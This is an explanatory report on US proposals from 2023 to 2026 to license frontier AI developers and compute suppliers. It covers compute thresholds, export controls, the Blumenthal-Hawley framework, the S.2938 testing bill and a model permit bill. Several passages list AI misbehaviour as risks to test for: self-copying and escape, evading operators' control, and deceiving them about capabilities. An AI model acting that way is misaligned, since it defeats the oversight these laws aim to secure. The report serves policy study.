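# US Proposals to Make Frontier Computing Power Depend on a Federal AI License

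## What it means to make computing power depend on a license

Between 2023 and 2026, members of the US Congress and several advocacy groups proposed requiring companies to get federal permission to train or release the most powerful AI systems. Some of these proposals would also put duties on the suppliers of computing power, meaning firms that sell AI chips, rent them out, or own the buildings that hold them. As of December 2026, none is law. People usually call these proposals "AI licensing", but many plans with that label would not require chip sellers or cloud companies to check whether a customer has a license. Some plans that do put duties on those companies include no license at all.

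A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, though each bill defines the term differently. Compute is the processing power used to train or run such models, counted in single steps of arithmetic called operations. A training run is the process that produces a model, and it lasts weeks or months on many chips. Inference is running the finished model for users. "Compute supplier" here means anyone who sells AI chips, rents them out as a cloud service or owns the data center that holds them. An infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) provider, a term used in legal texts, is a cloud company that rents out computing on which customers run their own software.

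### Why regulators look at the chips

A trained model is a file and an algorithm can be described in a paper, so both cost almost nothing to copy, and nobody can recall them once they are released. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases its case for regulating compute on how chips differ from both. Two companies cannot use the same chip at the same moment, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off, if only by unplugging it. Officials can count chips and look up how many operations per second each one performs. Only a handful of firms design and make the advanced ones, and a frontier training run needs so many of them in one place that the site is hard to hide.

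How hard it is to find large computing sites has changed a good deal since 2024. The same work used as its example an Amazon cluster of 20,000 chips drawing about 25 megawatts. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is a list from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. By November 2026, the largest site on it was one that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, with a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 that the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch finds these sites using satellite images, company statements and the permits that builders must file locally, and it often works out a site's power from the cooling equipment it can see in the images. Sites under about 100 megawatts are harder to find, and Epoch warns that together they could add up to a lot.

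Satellite images can show a regulator where a data center is, but not what is running inside it. A large site can run many jobs for many customers at once. To learn that one of those jobs is a frontier training run, the government needs the developer or the supplier to report it. Most of the argument about suppliers' duties is about what happens after a regulator has located the data center.

A few companies control access to most of the world's AI computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Four or five customers accounted for about half of Nvidia's data-center revenue, according to Epoch AI's summary of the company's disclosures.

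The design of any license check depends on who owns the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which could refuse to serve them. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to parent companies that own enormous numbers of chips, so Google, for example, would be checking itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the chips used by five leading labs at the end of 2025, with wide error bars. On its middle figures, OpenAI and Anthropic account for a little under half of the total.

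### Compute thresholds

The proposals would require a license only for computing above some threshold, which most of them measure in operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule" that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity, such as the compute used in training. The best-known value is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. It entered US policy with Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. A 2024 Senate bill, S.5616, also used it. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth as much. Such a threshold is attractive because it leaves nearly everyone unaffected. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and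 only once or twice a year each.

Biden's order also set a threshold for speed. It covered clusters in a single data center that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough links between the machines. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, though a month is more realistic because real training runs get well under full speed from their chips. The choice of measure determines who carries the duty, because total operations describe a training run, which has a developer, while operations per second describe a machine. A law based on speed can put the duty on whoever owns the machine, even if the owner never trains anything.

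A threshold also does not determine which rules apply above it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, separates "strict" thresholds, above which an activity is banned, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a license or monitoring. Three of the eight proposals set both kinds for training compute, and two of those three start regulation at 10^25 operations and the ban at 10^27. So a bill's use of 10^26 is not evidence that it requires a license, since the bill may only require filing a form above that threshold.

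Fixed thresholds also become outdated, because the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that pace, models would reach a threshold set at ten times the current record in about twenty months. In early 2024 no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations. Thresholds are also becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that developers now gain more than they used to from reinforcement learning, a further stage of training after the main one, and from letting a model use more compute during inference, when it answers. Yet every threshold regime surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) counts training operations, and none attaches a duty to inference. These problems don't make thresholds useless, but a bill that sets a number without a procedure for changing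 it will soon be out of date.

### Licenses and the things people mistake for them

A license, which some texts call a "permit", is permission that someone must obtain before an act for the act to be lawful. For example, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, even if that takes two years.

Registration is a duty to tell the government about a model, a training run or a facility, without needing its permission. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives company registration as a basic example. A new company files its details and names an agent to accept legal papers, and nobody at the registry judges whether the business is a good idea. The paper proposes a registry of frontier models without licensing, but it would require businesses that use a frontier model to verify that the developer had registered it. An unregistered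 model would then lose its customers, which would give the registry some of the force of a license, though any developer willing to file could register.

A registration requirement can be a license in substance. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins "register" with the Federal Select Agent Program, which also inspects them and runs background checks on key staff. A laboratory may not hold the pathogens without a registration.

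Notification is a report of a single event, as when a doctor tells the health department about a case of measles. Executive Order 14110 worked mostly like this. A developer training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government and share its safety test results, and could then continue.

Blocking power is the authority to forbid the release of a particular model, where release is lawful unless forbidden. Similarly, foreign takeovers of American companies can go ahead unless the president blocks them on national security grounds. A moratorium stops everyone, for a fixed time or until some condition is met, regardless of the merits of any one case. For example, a town might halt all new construction until it finishes its zoning plan.

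The quickest way to tell a license from other controls is to ask what happens if officials do nothing. A developer that needs a license cannot proceed, while one subject only to a blocking power can. Under registration or notification, the developer can proceed once it has filed, and under an open-ended moratorium it cannot apply for permission at all. A slow or understaffed agency is therefore a problem for the developer under a license and for the public under a blocking power.

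A know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires a supplier of computing power to identify its customers, record who they are, and report suspicious ones, as a bank does when someone opens an account. A license check requires the supplier to refuse computing power to a customer who lacks a required license, as a pharmacist refuses to hand over certain drugs without a prescription. A cloud company can know who its customer is and have no legal reason to turn that customer away, though much writing on the subject confuses the two duties. California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, is a state-level example. The bill would have put obligations on compute providers as well as developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts, but it did not include a license.

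### Four questions

With these terms in place, four questions sort the federal proposals better than their titles do.

1. Does a developer need federal permission before training, before release, or at neither point?
2. Must a compute supplier find out who its customer is?
3. Must it refuse a customer who lacks a required license?
4. What happens to a supplier that does not?

The timing of a license requirement affects what officials can judge and whether suppliers can check for a license. If a developer needs permission before training, officials can assess only the company, its plans and its security, because there is no model to test. If it needs permission only before release, officials can test the model, but by then someone could steal it or the developer could use it internally. A cloud company can ask for the license when a customer requests chips if the law requires one before training.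 If the law requires one only before release, the customer may lawfully train without it and may not have a license to show.

A proposal that does not require developers to have a license cannot sensibly require suppliers to refuse computing power to developers without one. But a law can require developers to have licenses without placing any duty on suppliers, and rely on punishing developers who break it.

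Executive Order 14110 required no permission at any point. It provided for a KYC rule that covered only foreign customers using cloud compute above the training threshold, and suppliers had to report these customers but did not have to turn them away. Even this limited rule assumed that cloud companies can identify the relevant training runs and will report them reliably, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes as unverified.

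### The license that already exists

US law already makes some computing power depend on a federal license. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has required sellers to get a license before shipping the most advanced AI chips to China. A seller who is refused a license cannot legally ship the chips, and willful violations can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. But the license only covers the seller's shipment of chips, and no one needs it to train an AI model.

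This is also why the system doesn't cover a developer in the United States. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an export of goods means an actual shipment "out of the United States". Moving items within the country is expressly not an export, and the rules on in-country transfers apply only to foreign countries. Nvidia can therefore sell 100,000 chips without an export license to a data center in Texas, for an American company's training run of any size.

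For years the system also left out cloud services. BIS took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent them in a third country. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center providing significant compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units on BIS's scale of chip performance, or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

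That is much closer to a license check than anything before it, because the exporter has to consider who will use the chips after the sale. But it still applies only when chips are shipped or transferred abroad, and BIS (2026) says its purpose is to stop circumvention through data centers in third countries. The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created a worldwide, tiered licensing system for advanced chips. BIS had declined to enforce the Diffusion Rule since May 2025.

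Export law can also restrict who uses an American developer's models. CSIS reports that on June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive blocking non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The directive did not require Anthropic to get permission before training them.

### From a framework to a law

The proposals are frameworks, model bills, discussion drafts, or introduced bills, and only an introduced bill can become law. A framework is a statement of principles from legislators, usually a page or two, with no legal text. One example is the 2023 plan from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, listed a licensing regime as the first of the plan's five pillars and noted reports that a bill would follow. A model bill is draft legislation that an outside group writes, hoping a legislator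 will introduce it. A discussion draft is legal text that a legislator circulates for comment before introducing a bill. An introduced bill has a sponsor in Congress and a number, such as S.5616 for a Senate bill.

Only members of Congress can introduce bills. Each bill then goes to a committee, whose chair decides which of the many bills get any attention. The committee may hold a hearing, but the most important step is the markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority in favor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). Most bills that fail never get a markup, so they fail without anyone having to vote against them.

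In the House, the majority party's leaders then decide whether the bill reaches the floor. In the Senate, ending debate on a contested bill usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. Both chambers must pass identical text before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

All of this has to happen within the two-year Congress in which the member introduced the bill. Unpassed AI bills from the 118th Congress lapsed when it ended on January 3, 2025. The 119th ends on January 3, 2027. To try again in the next Congress, a sponsor must reintroduce the bill under a new number and wait for a committee chair to take it up.

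## The Blumenthal-Hawley plan to license AI developers

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, did most of the early work on licensing AI developers. In 2023 Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They held three hearings on AI and in September published a framework for a law, with licensing as its first item. The licensing plan never became a bill. In 2025 they introduced a narrower bill that would require developers to let the Energy Department test their largest models.

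### Altman's proposal in May 2023

On May 16, 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the subcommittee that the government should license companies like his. His written statement was more cautious. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capabilities. Because this wording allowed for registration instead of licensing, it left open whether a developer would need permission at all.

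Altman was firmer in the hearing room. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness which two or three rules they would make. According to the U.S. Senate's record, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. He also wanted tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

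Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, argued for a license by comparing AI to nuclear power. Nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, he said, and a company that can lose its license has a strong reason to behave. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, argued that an agency has to keep up with technology because Congress can't. Several senators were also thinking of social media, which they believed Congress had left alone for far too long.

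Reactor inspectors work from established engineering standards, and AI had nothing similar in 2023, which weakens the nuclear comparison. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators a month after he testified, Altman (2023) said that OpenAI and other labs were still researching standardized tests for dangerous capabilities, so his proposed license would have depended on unfinished tests. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, preferred the Food and Drug Administration as a model. A developer would have to make a "safety case", an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would review it. This approach is better suited to a lack of standard tests because the developer has to persuade the reviewers and would not get approval if the evidence were thin.

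Altman was less clear about timing. His written statement covers both development and release, and the tests he described to Kennedy come before release. But he also told Hawley that a model should have to meet safety standards "before training".

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where the licensing threshold should be set. Altman said that an amount of training compute would be the easiest threshold, but that the number would have to change, perhaps falling as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and gave the offhand examples of a model that can manipulate people's beliefs and one that can help create new biological agents. A capability threshold would make it hard to have suppliers check for licenses, because a cloud company can count the operations a customer uses but has no reliable way of knowing beforehand whether the finished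 model will be good at biology.

In his written answers, Altman limited the licensing scheme to future models more capable than those that developers had already shown to be safe. He also told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that it was not for what models could do at the time, so it would not have covered the products OpenAI was then selling. He compared the scheme to the licenses that governments require in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. He left open how to define the models and how to spare small firms.

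The other witness, IBM's Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted existing regulators to govern particular uses of AI, although she conceded under Graham's questioning that some tools might need a license. Marcus warned that large companies might capture the regulator. Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, said the companies would "run circles around" a new agency that lacked money and scientists of its own.

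### Microsoft's plan to license data centers

Altman's plan placed the duties on developers. Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft published a plan that also covered data centers. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and owned the Iowa supercomputer on which OpenAI had developed GPT-4, its most advanced model at the time. Both companies would therefore probably have needed licenses.

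Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) divides the industry into layers. Existing law would govern applications, such as a bank's use of AI in lending. A new agency would license the development and deployment of "highly capable" models. A developer might have to give notice of large training runs, assess the risks, and let outside experts test the model before release. Microsoft suggested starting with a compute threshold, which it called imperfect, and later replacing it with a threshold based on capabilities.

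Microsoft's blueprint would also have the government license data centers. Microsoft wanted AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as the electrical grid, to run only in licensed data centers, so that the operators could step in if a system's own controls failed. It also proposed licensing operators of data centers used to test or deploy highly capable models, to help the regulator enforce the licensing of the models themselves. A chart in the blueprint extends this requirement to data centers used for training. Operators would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and possibly for compliance with export controls. Microsoft said that operators would not have to be giant cloud companies and that a developer could qualify with its own machines.

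The checks required of cloud companies are much vaguer. In some sensitive cases they would identify the customers who use a model, which is a check on users rather than on training. For training, Microsoft wrote that know-your-customer procedures could help regulators "get comfortable" that developers held the right licenses. It suggested that operators could report any use of compute that looked like a large training run, so that the regulator could investigate. It did not propose that operators turn away unlicensed developers.

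Microsoft's plan put the firmer duty on developers, who would have to "know the cloud", meaning that they would check the supplier's license and put their powerful models only on licensed infrastructure. A data center without a license would therefore lose its frontier customers. An unlicensed developer might still rent chips and train a model, though it would risk being reported to the regulator. The plan did make some computing power depend on a federal license, but mainly on the data center operator's license rather than the developer's.

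### The framework of September 2023

Graham turned his own argument into a bill in July 2023. He and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which would have required the largest online platforms to get a license from a new federal commission. The requirement was based on a platform's dominance, so a company would not have needed a license just to train or release an AI model.

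Blumenthal and Hawley released their plan in September as the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. The text, from Senator Blumenthal's office, is about a page long and has five headings.

The plan's first proposal is a licensing requirement. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" or models for high-risk situations. The plan cites GPT-4 as an example of the first category and facial recognition as an example of the second. This is broader than what Altman had asked for. GPT-4 was already on sale, so the plan covered OpenAI's existing product as well as its future ones. A facial recognition system can also be small and cheap to train, so a start-up with a few chips could need a license even if it stayed far below any plausible compute threshold.

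The senators used "register" and "license" almost interchangeably, but the conditions they proposed are those of a license. A developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit companies "seeking licenses", so a company could presumably be denied one. These conditions mostly concern how the company runs itself, so the license seems closer to a bank's charter than to the approval of a single drug. It is unclear whether officials would also judge each model.

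The oversight body would work with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general, an office both senators had held. It would also report on AI's economic effects, including on jobs. Its staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, meant to limit capture and deal with officials who move between the agency and the industry. These rules partly address Marcus's warning. They do less to address Blumenthal's, because the framework doesn't cover the agency's budget or how it would hire scientists.

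Under the framework's next heading, the oversight body could act against a company whose model breaches privacy, violates civil rights or causes other legally recognized harm, and victims could sue. The senators wanted Congress to make clear that AI gets no protection from Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post. They also wanted direct bans on some harms, including sexual deepfakes of real people and election interference. Nothing in the text makes a license a defense, so a licensed company could still lose in court.

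The framework mentions hardware only under national security, where the senators called for export controls, sanctions and other restrictions to limit the transfer of advanced models, hardware and related equipment to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries that commit gross human rights violations. These restrictions would affect chip makers' sales abroad, as the export rules of October 2022 already did. The framework proposes no similar restrictions on sales within the United States.

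The framework's remaining headings concern disclosure and consumers. Developers would have to publish information about their models' training data, accuracy and limits, and the oversight body would keep a public database of models and serious incidents. Users would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI. Companies using AI for important decisions would have to install "safety brakes", such as giving people notice and letting them ask for a human review.

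The framework answers only part of the first of the four questions. Developers need permission, but the senators never specified which act is unlawful without it. The testing requirement suggests a license before release, while the phrase "companies developing" would fit a license before training. Cloud companies and data centers have no duty to identify their customers or refuse unlicensed ones, so they face no penalty for serving them. The framework sets no compute threshold and, beyond a general reference to enforcement, states no punishment for a developer that goes ahead without a license. A one-page plan can leave these details for later, but a bill has to include them. CSET similarly commented that the government has to define the key elements before it can license AI firms properly.

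### The September hearing

On September 12, 2023, within days of releasing the framework, Blumenthal told the subcommittee's third AI hearing that he hoped for legislation "by the end of this year". The transcript, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), also records him saying that there would be regulation and that the only question was "how soon and what".

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported the licensing plan and compared it to requiring a driver's license. He called licensing indispensable for some high-risk cases but not enough for every problem, and he did not want the new agency to take over drug approvals from the FDA. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), Smith asked for licensed data centers, which the framework had left out. He also took "safety brakes" to mean a way of shutting down an AI system that runs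 something like the power grid, which is much more than notice and human review.

Smith's list of know-your-customer duties left out the reports on large training runs that Microsoft had proposed in May. Those reports were the part of the earlier plan most likely to expose an unlicensed developer. Smith still wanted developers to use licensed clouds, and clouds to identify the people using powerful models in sensitive cases.

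William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need licenses. He was dismissive about frontier models, calling uncontrollable general AI "science fiction", and told the senators that no nation and no company "controls a chokepoint to AI development". Enforcing a license through chip sales assumes roughly the opposite. Dally's evidence was that American chips have foreign competitors and that AI software can cross the world at the press of a button. He was right about software, but that has little bearing on chips, which have to be physically shipped. His claim about foreign competition came on behalf of a company with a great deal to lose from restrictions on its sales.

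Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, said that audits and certifications are necessary but are half measures that companies turn into box-checking, and that lawmakers should ask whether some systems ought to exist at all. He wanted to prohibit emotion recognition, predictive policing and biometric surveillance in public spaces. He therefore disagreed with the framework, which would have licensed facial recognition and so allowed it for companies judged careful enough.

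Kennedy thought the Senate was "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed bill, and he expected baby steps. His own was a short bill with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, that would require that consumers be told when a machine had generated what they were seeing and who owned the machine. His forecast proved the best of the day, since the year ended without a licensing bill from Blumenthal and Hawley.

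### The 2025 bill on testing

By 2025 the tone in Washington had changed. When Altman returned to testify in May, before the Senate Commerce Committee, he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025). Hawley and Blumenthal still pursued regulation, and on September 29, 2025, they introduced S.2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill replaces the license with compulsory testing and adds the threshold and penalty that their framework lacked.

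The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Each change would therefore require a vote in both chambers and normally the president's signature, which is slow given how fast training compute grows.

A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, and taking steps to start a training run is enough to qualify. Besides the famous labs, this would include a company that downloads an open model above the threshold and substantially reworks it. A cloud company that rents out the chips would be covered only if it also owned or modified the model.

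Within 90 days of enactment, the Energy Department would have to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would offer standardized and classified tests, including attacks by red teams that imitate skilled adversaries, to collect data on how likely a system is to cause certain incidents. Some of these incidents are familiar fears of AI safety researchers, such as a system escaping its operators' control, deceiving them about its abilities, or becoming a weapon for a foreign adversary. Others, such as a "significant erosion" of civil liberties and healthy labor markets, are much harder to test for. Each participant would receive a formal report on the risks.

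Every covered developer must take part in the program and give the Secretary, on request, whatever the program needs. That can include the code, the training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. No one may deploy a covered system without doing both. Deploying means giving access to anyone outside the developer's custody, whether by selling the system or by publishing it as open source. A company could use a new model internally without deploying it, but it would still have to take part in the program and hand over materials on request.

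The fine is at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no upper limit. It applies to withholding information as well as to unlawful release. A lab that refused for 30 days to hand over its weights would owe at least $30 million, even if it had released nothing. A year of violation would cost at least $365 million, which would ruin most start-ups but which Microsoft or Google could pay without much trouble.

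Whether this is a license under another name depends largely on what "participate" means, which the bill does not define. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary on a security blog, called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because of the compulsory disclosure and the fines, but noted that the Energy Department would get no power to regulate developers. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, a notice from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote that developers would have to submit their systems for testing before deployment.

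The bill's text is less strict than MacKenzie's summary. It sets no passing grade, gives the Secretary no express power to reject a model, and does not require the tests to be finished before release. On the most natural reading, a developer that joins the program and answers every request may release its model even if the department reports that the model is dangerous. The developer may also release it if officials never test it, so on this reading the bill does not create a license.

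But the Secretary might conclude that a developer has not participated until the tests are complete. The bill sets no deadline for the tests, so a slow department could then hold up a release for months. The ban on deployment also has no delayed start date, while the department has 90 days to create the program, and it is unclear how a developer could participate before the program exists. As written, S.2938 is a testing mandate with a condition on release. It could work as a license if the department chose to run it that way and the courts agreed.

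S.2938 places no duties on compute suppliers. A cloud company would not have to identify its customers or refuse those that had skipped the program, and it would face no penalty for serving them. The bill addresses suppliers only through a plan for permanent oversight, which the Secretary must send to Congress within 360 days of enactment and update every year. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, so the license proposed in the 2023 framework appears only as a recommendation for a later Congress to consider. The plan must also outline proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware, computing resources and cloud deployments, which the framework did not mention. The program must separately develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including possible nationalization, and it would end after seven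 years unless Congress renewed it.

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, although its two sponsors had held their hearings in the Judiciary Committee. In June 2026, the online tracker LegisLetter's entry for the bill, *S. 2938*, still listed that referral as the latest action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends unless it passes first.

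## Model bills that would license hardware, training and release

The framework that Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023 called for a license but did not specify which activities would require one. Six months later, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, released a complete model bill, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), which would have required separate federal permits to own the hardware, train a model on it, hold the trained model's weights, and release the model. CAIP wrote a new version in 2025. No member of Congress introduced either version, but the 2024 text is the fullest design for an AI license from this period.

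In *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes as thezvi and worries about catastrophic risks from AI, went through the 2024 bill section by section. He supports most of its core ideas but criticizes its drafting. He relied on Gemini, Google's AI model, for the sections on rulemaking, and read the main one himself only after a critic quoted it.

### Gladstone AI's action plan

CAIP first presented its bill as the counterpart to one part of a plan by Gladstone AI, a company that had spent thirteen months on a report the State Department commissioned. That report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), addresses the risks that someone might turn advanced AI into a weapon or that developers might lose control of it. It draws on conversations with more than 200 people in government, at cloud companies and at AI labs. According to a notice at the front, the views in the report are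 not the department's.

The plan has five "lines of effort". In the first, the executive branch would impose interim safeguards and supply-chain controls within one to three years. In the fourth, which is set four or more years ahead, Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with power to make rules and to license AI development and deployment. Congress would also define emergency powers and write criminal and civil liability rules that could reach every level of the supply chain.

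The bill from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) covers the same subjects and gives its agency almost the same name, but Congress could have passed it without waiting for the earlier stages. In March 2024, CAIP wrote that the bill "corresponds to Line of Effort 4", but that CAIP did not necessarily agree with everything in Gladstone's 284 pages. When CAIP republished the bill on April 9, the new page did not mention Gladstone.

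Gladstone also proposed a way to set the thresholds. It starts from a "breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train from scratch a system that equals the current best. Government planners decide how much warning they need, and regulators then set limits to preserve that much time. Harris and colleagues use the example of 18 months to train a model equal to GPT-4.

GPT-4's training took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Completing that many in 18 months, or about 47 million seconds, requires about 4.4 × 10^17 operations per second. About 450 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that at full rated speed, or roughly 1,100 at a more realistic 40%. To preserve the 18 months, regulators would have to keep anyone without a license below that number of chips. The plan uses worst-case assumptions, which could include better algorithms than GPT-4's, and these would lower the limit further.

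*On the Gladstone Report* (Mowshowitz, 2024) describes the plan's example tiers, which began at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations. The plan treated models in the top tier as too dangerous to develop for now. That tier would have included GPT-4, which OpenAI had been selling for a year. One of the report's writers replied under the post that the numbers illustrated the method and were not recommendations. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but expected people to treat the numbers as a proposal anyway.

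### The agency and its tiers

CAIP's bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. The agency could hire faster than other agencies and pay 150% of the usual base salary for many jobs. Blumenthal warned in 2023 that companies would outmaneuver a regulator without its own scientists. The higher pay would help the agency recruit them, but the ban on recent lab employees in senior posts would exclude many of the people who know frontier models best. Mowshowitz also worried about revolving doors but thought the rule might be too harsh.

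The bill sorts AI systems into tiers of concern. A system starts out as "low-concern" if its final training run used fewer than 10^24 operations. Developers of low-concern systems have no duties. A training run on 1,000 H100 chips at 40% of their rated speed would reach 10^24 operations in about a month.

From 10^24 up, a system is "medium-concern" unless it meets the test for a higher tier. The developer does not need a permit but must register a training plan in advance. The plan names the developer, the system's purpose, the most compute it will use and where the training will happen, including any cloud service. It must also give the system's final scores on the agency's chosen benchmarks, which Mowshowitz found strange to ask for before training. The developer must then test the system every month. If it scores 80% on any of certain listed benchmarks, it counts as "high-concern" and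 training must stop.

Stopping in the middle of a run could be expensive. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for each chip, 10,000 rented chips cost $480,000 a day, or about $29 million over the 60 days the agency would get to decide on a permit. A careful developer would probably apply for one before starting.

A high-concern system has at least one capability that could pose "major security risks", or has capabilities at or very near the frontier of AI development. Under the second criterion, a new frontier model would need permits even if nobody had shown that it could do anything dangerous. The bill exempts existing systems.

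The bill also has a tier for "extremely high-concern" systems, which resembles Gladstone's top tier but has no numerical threshold. The agency would have 12 months to define the tier and 30 months to set the rules for deployment. Under those rules, it would have to consider, among other things, whether a developer has mathematical proof that its system is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend, and whether the system is inherently unable to assist with weapons of mass destruction or copy itself without human help. Mowshowitz doubted that any system powerful enough for this tier could meet such standards, so he read the section as a ban until someone invents better safety methods.

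### Four permits

Each permit covers one particular thing, and a substantial change means a new application.

| Permit | What it covers | What requires a new application | What the agency would score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One specific collection of machines | Substantial additions or changes | Identifying and controlling customers, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
| Training | One AI system | Features missing from the original permit | Intended capabilities and why they are safe, predictions of how capabilities will develop, compute budget and schedule, plans for halting, protection against the model escaping |
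| Model weights | One set of weights | A different set | Knowing customers' real identities, preventing theft, limiting access to people with the proper permits, how dangerous the weights are |
| Deployment | One final version, for a specific set of users | A substantial change to the model or its users | Evidence of alignment, tracing, blocking use in countries without adequate AI safety laws, risks from later modifications, monitoring and shutdown, danger of catastrophic misuse |

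When a developer rents chips, the developer and the owner of the chips would hold different permits. For example, if OpenAI trained a model in a Microsoft data center, Microsoft would presumably need the hardware permit and OpenAI would need the training permit. Google would need both for its own models.

Mowshowitz saw the point of treating each stage separately, since each has its own risks, but he worried about how often companies would have to apply in ordinary business. The word "features" was a particular problem because, if it covers small additions to a product, a developer might need a new training permit for a change unrelated to safety. A change that makes the model faster or more efficient, however, might not count as a feature.

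### One application, from filing to appeal

The bill's fast track is a form of less than two pages for specialized systems such as weather forecasting, fraud detection and self-driving cars. A lab training a general-purpose successor to its best model would not qualify. The list of eligible systems also includes image generators and search engines, and Mowshowitz objected that a system's underlying capabilities matter rather than its declared use. Jules Robins, who read the bill at his request, made the related point that a powerful model trained for a narrow task, such as predicting supply and demand, might acquire broad abilities.

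The lab then pays a fee, whose amount the bill leaves open, and submits its plans. It has to describe the most capable system it intends to produce, explain why that would be safe, and give a theory predicting how the model's abilities will develop during training. It also needs a plan for telling the government, and possibly halting the run, if the model departs from those predictions. This is a lot to ask before training, but officials could check the run against the predictions.

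Three "AI Judges" decide each application with help from private technical evaluators. The judges are human officials. The agency's head appoints them, and the agency picks three at random for each case. The panel scores the lab's training plans and more general factors, including its insurance, its plan for detecting and reporting incidents, its record of forecasting capabilities, and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to do what it promises. The agency can also demand outside audits, limits on compute, or penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into the lab's systems.

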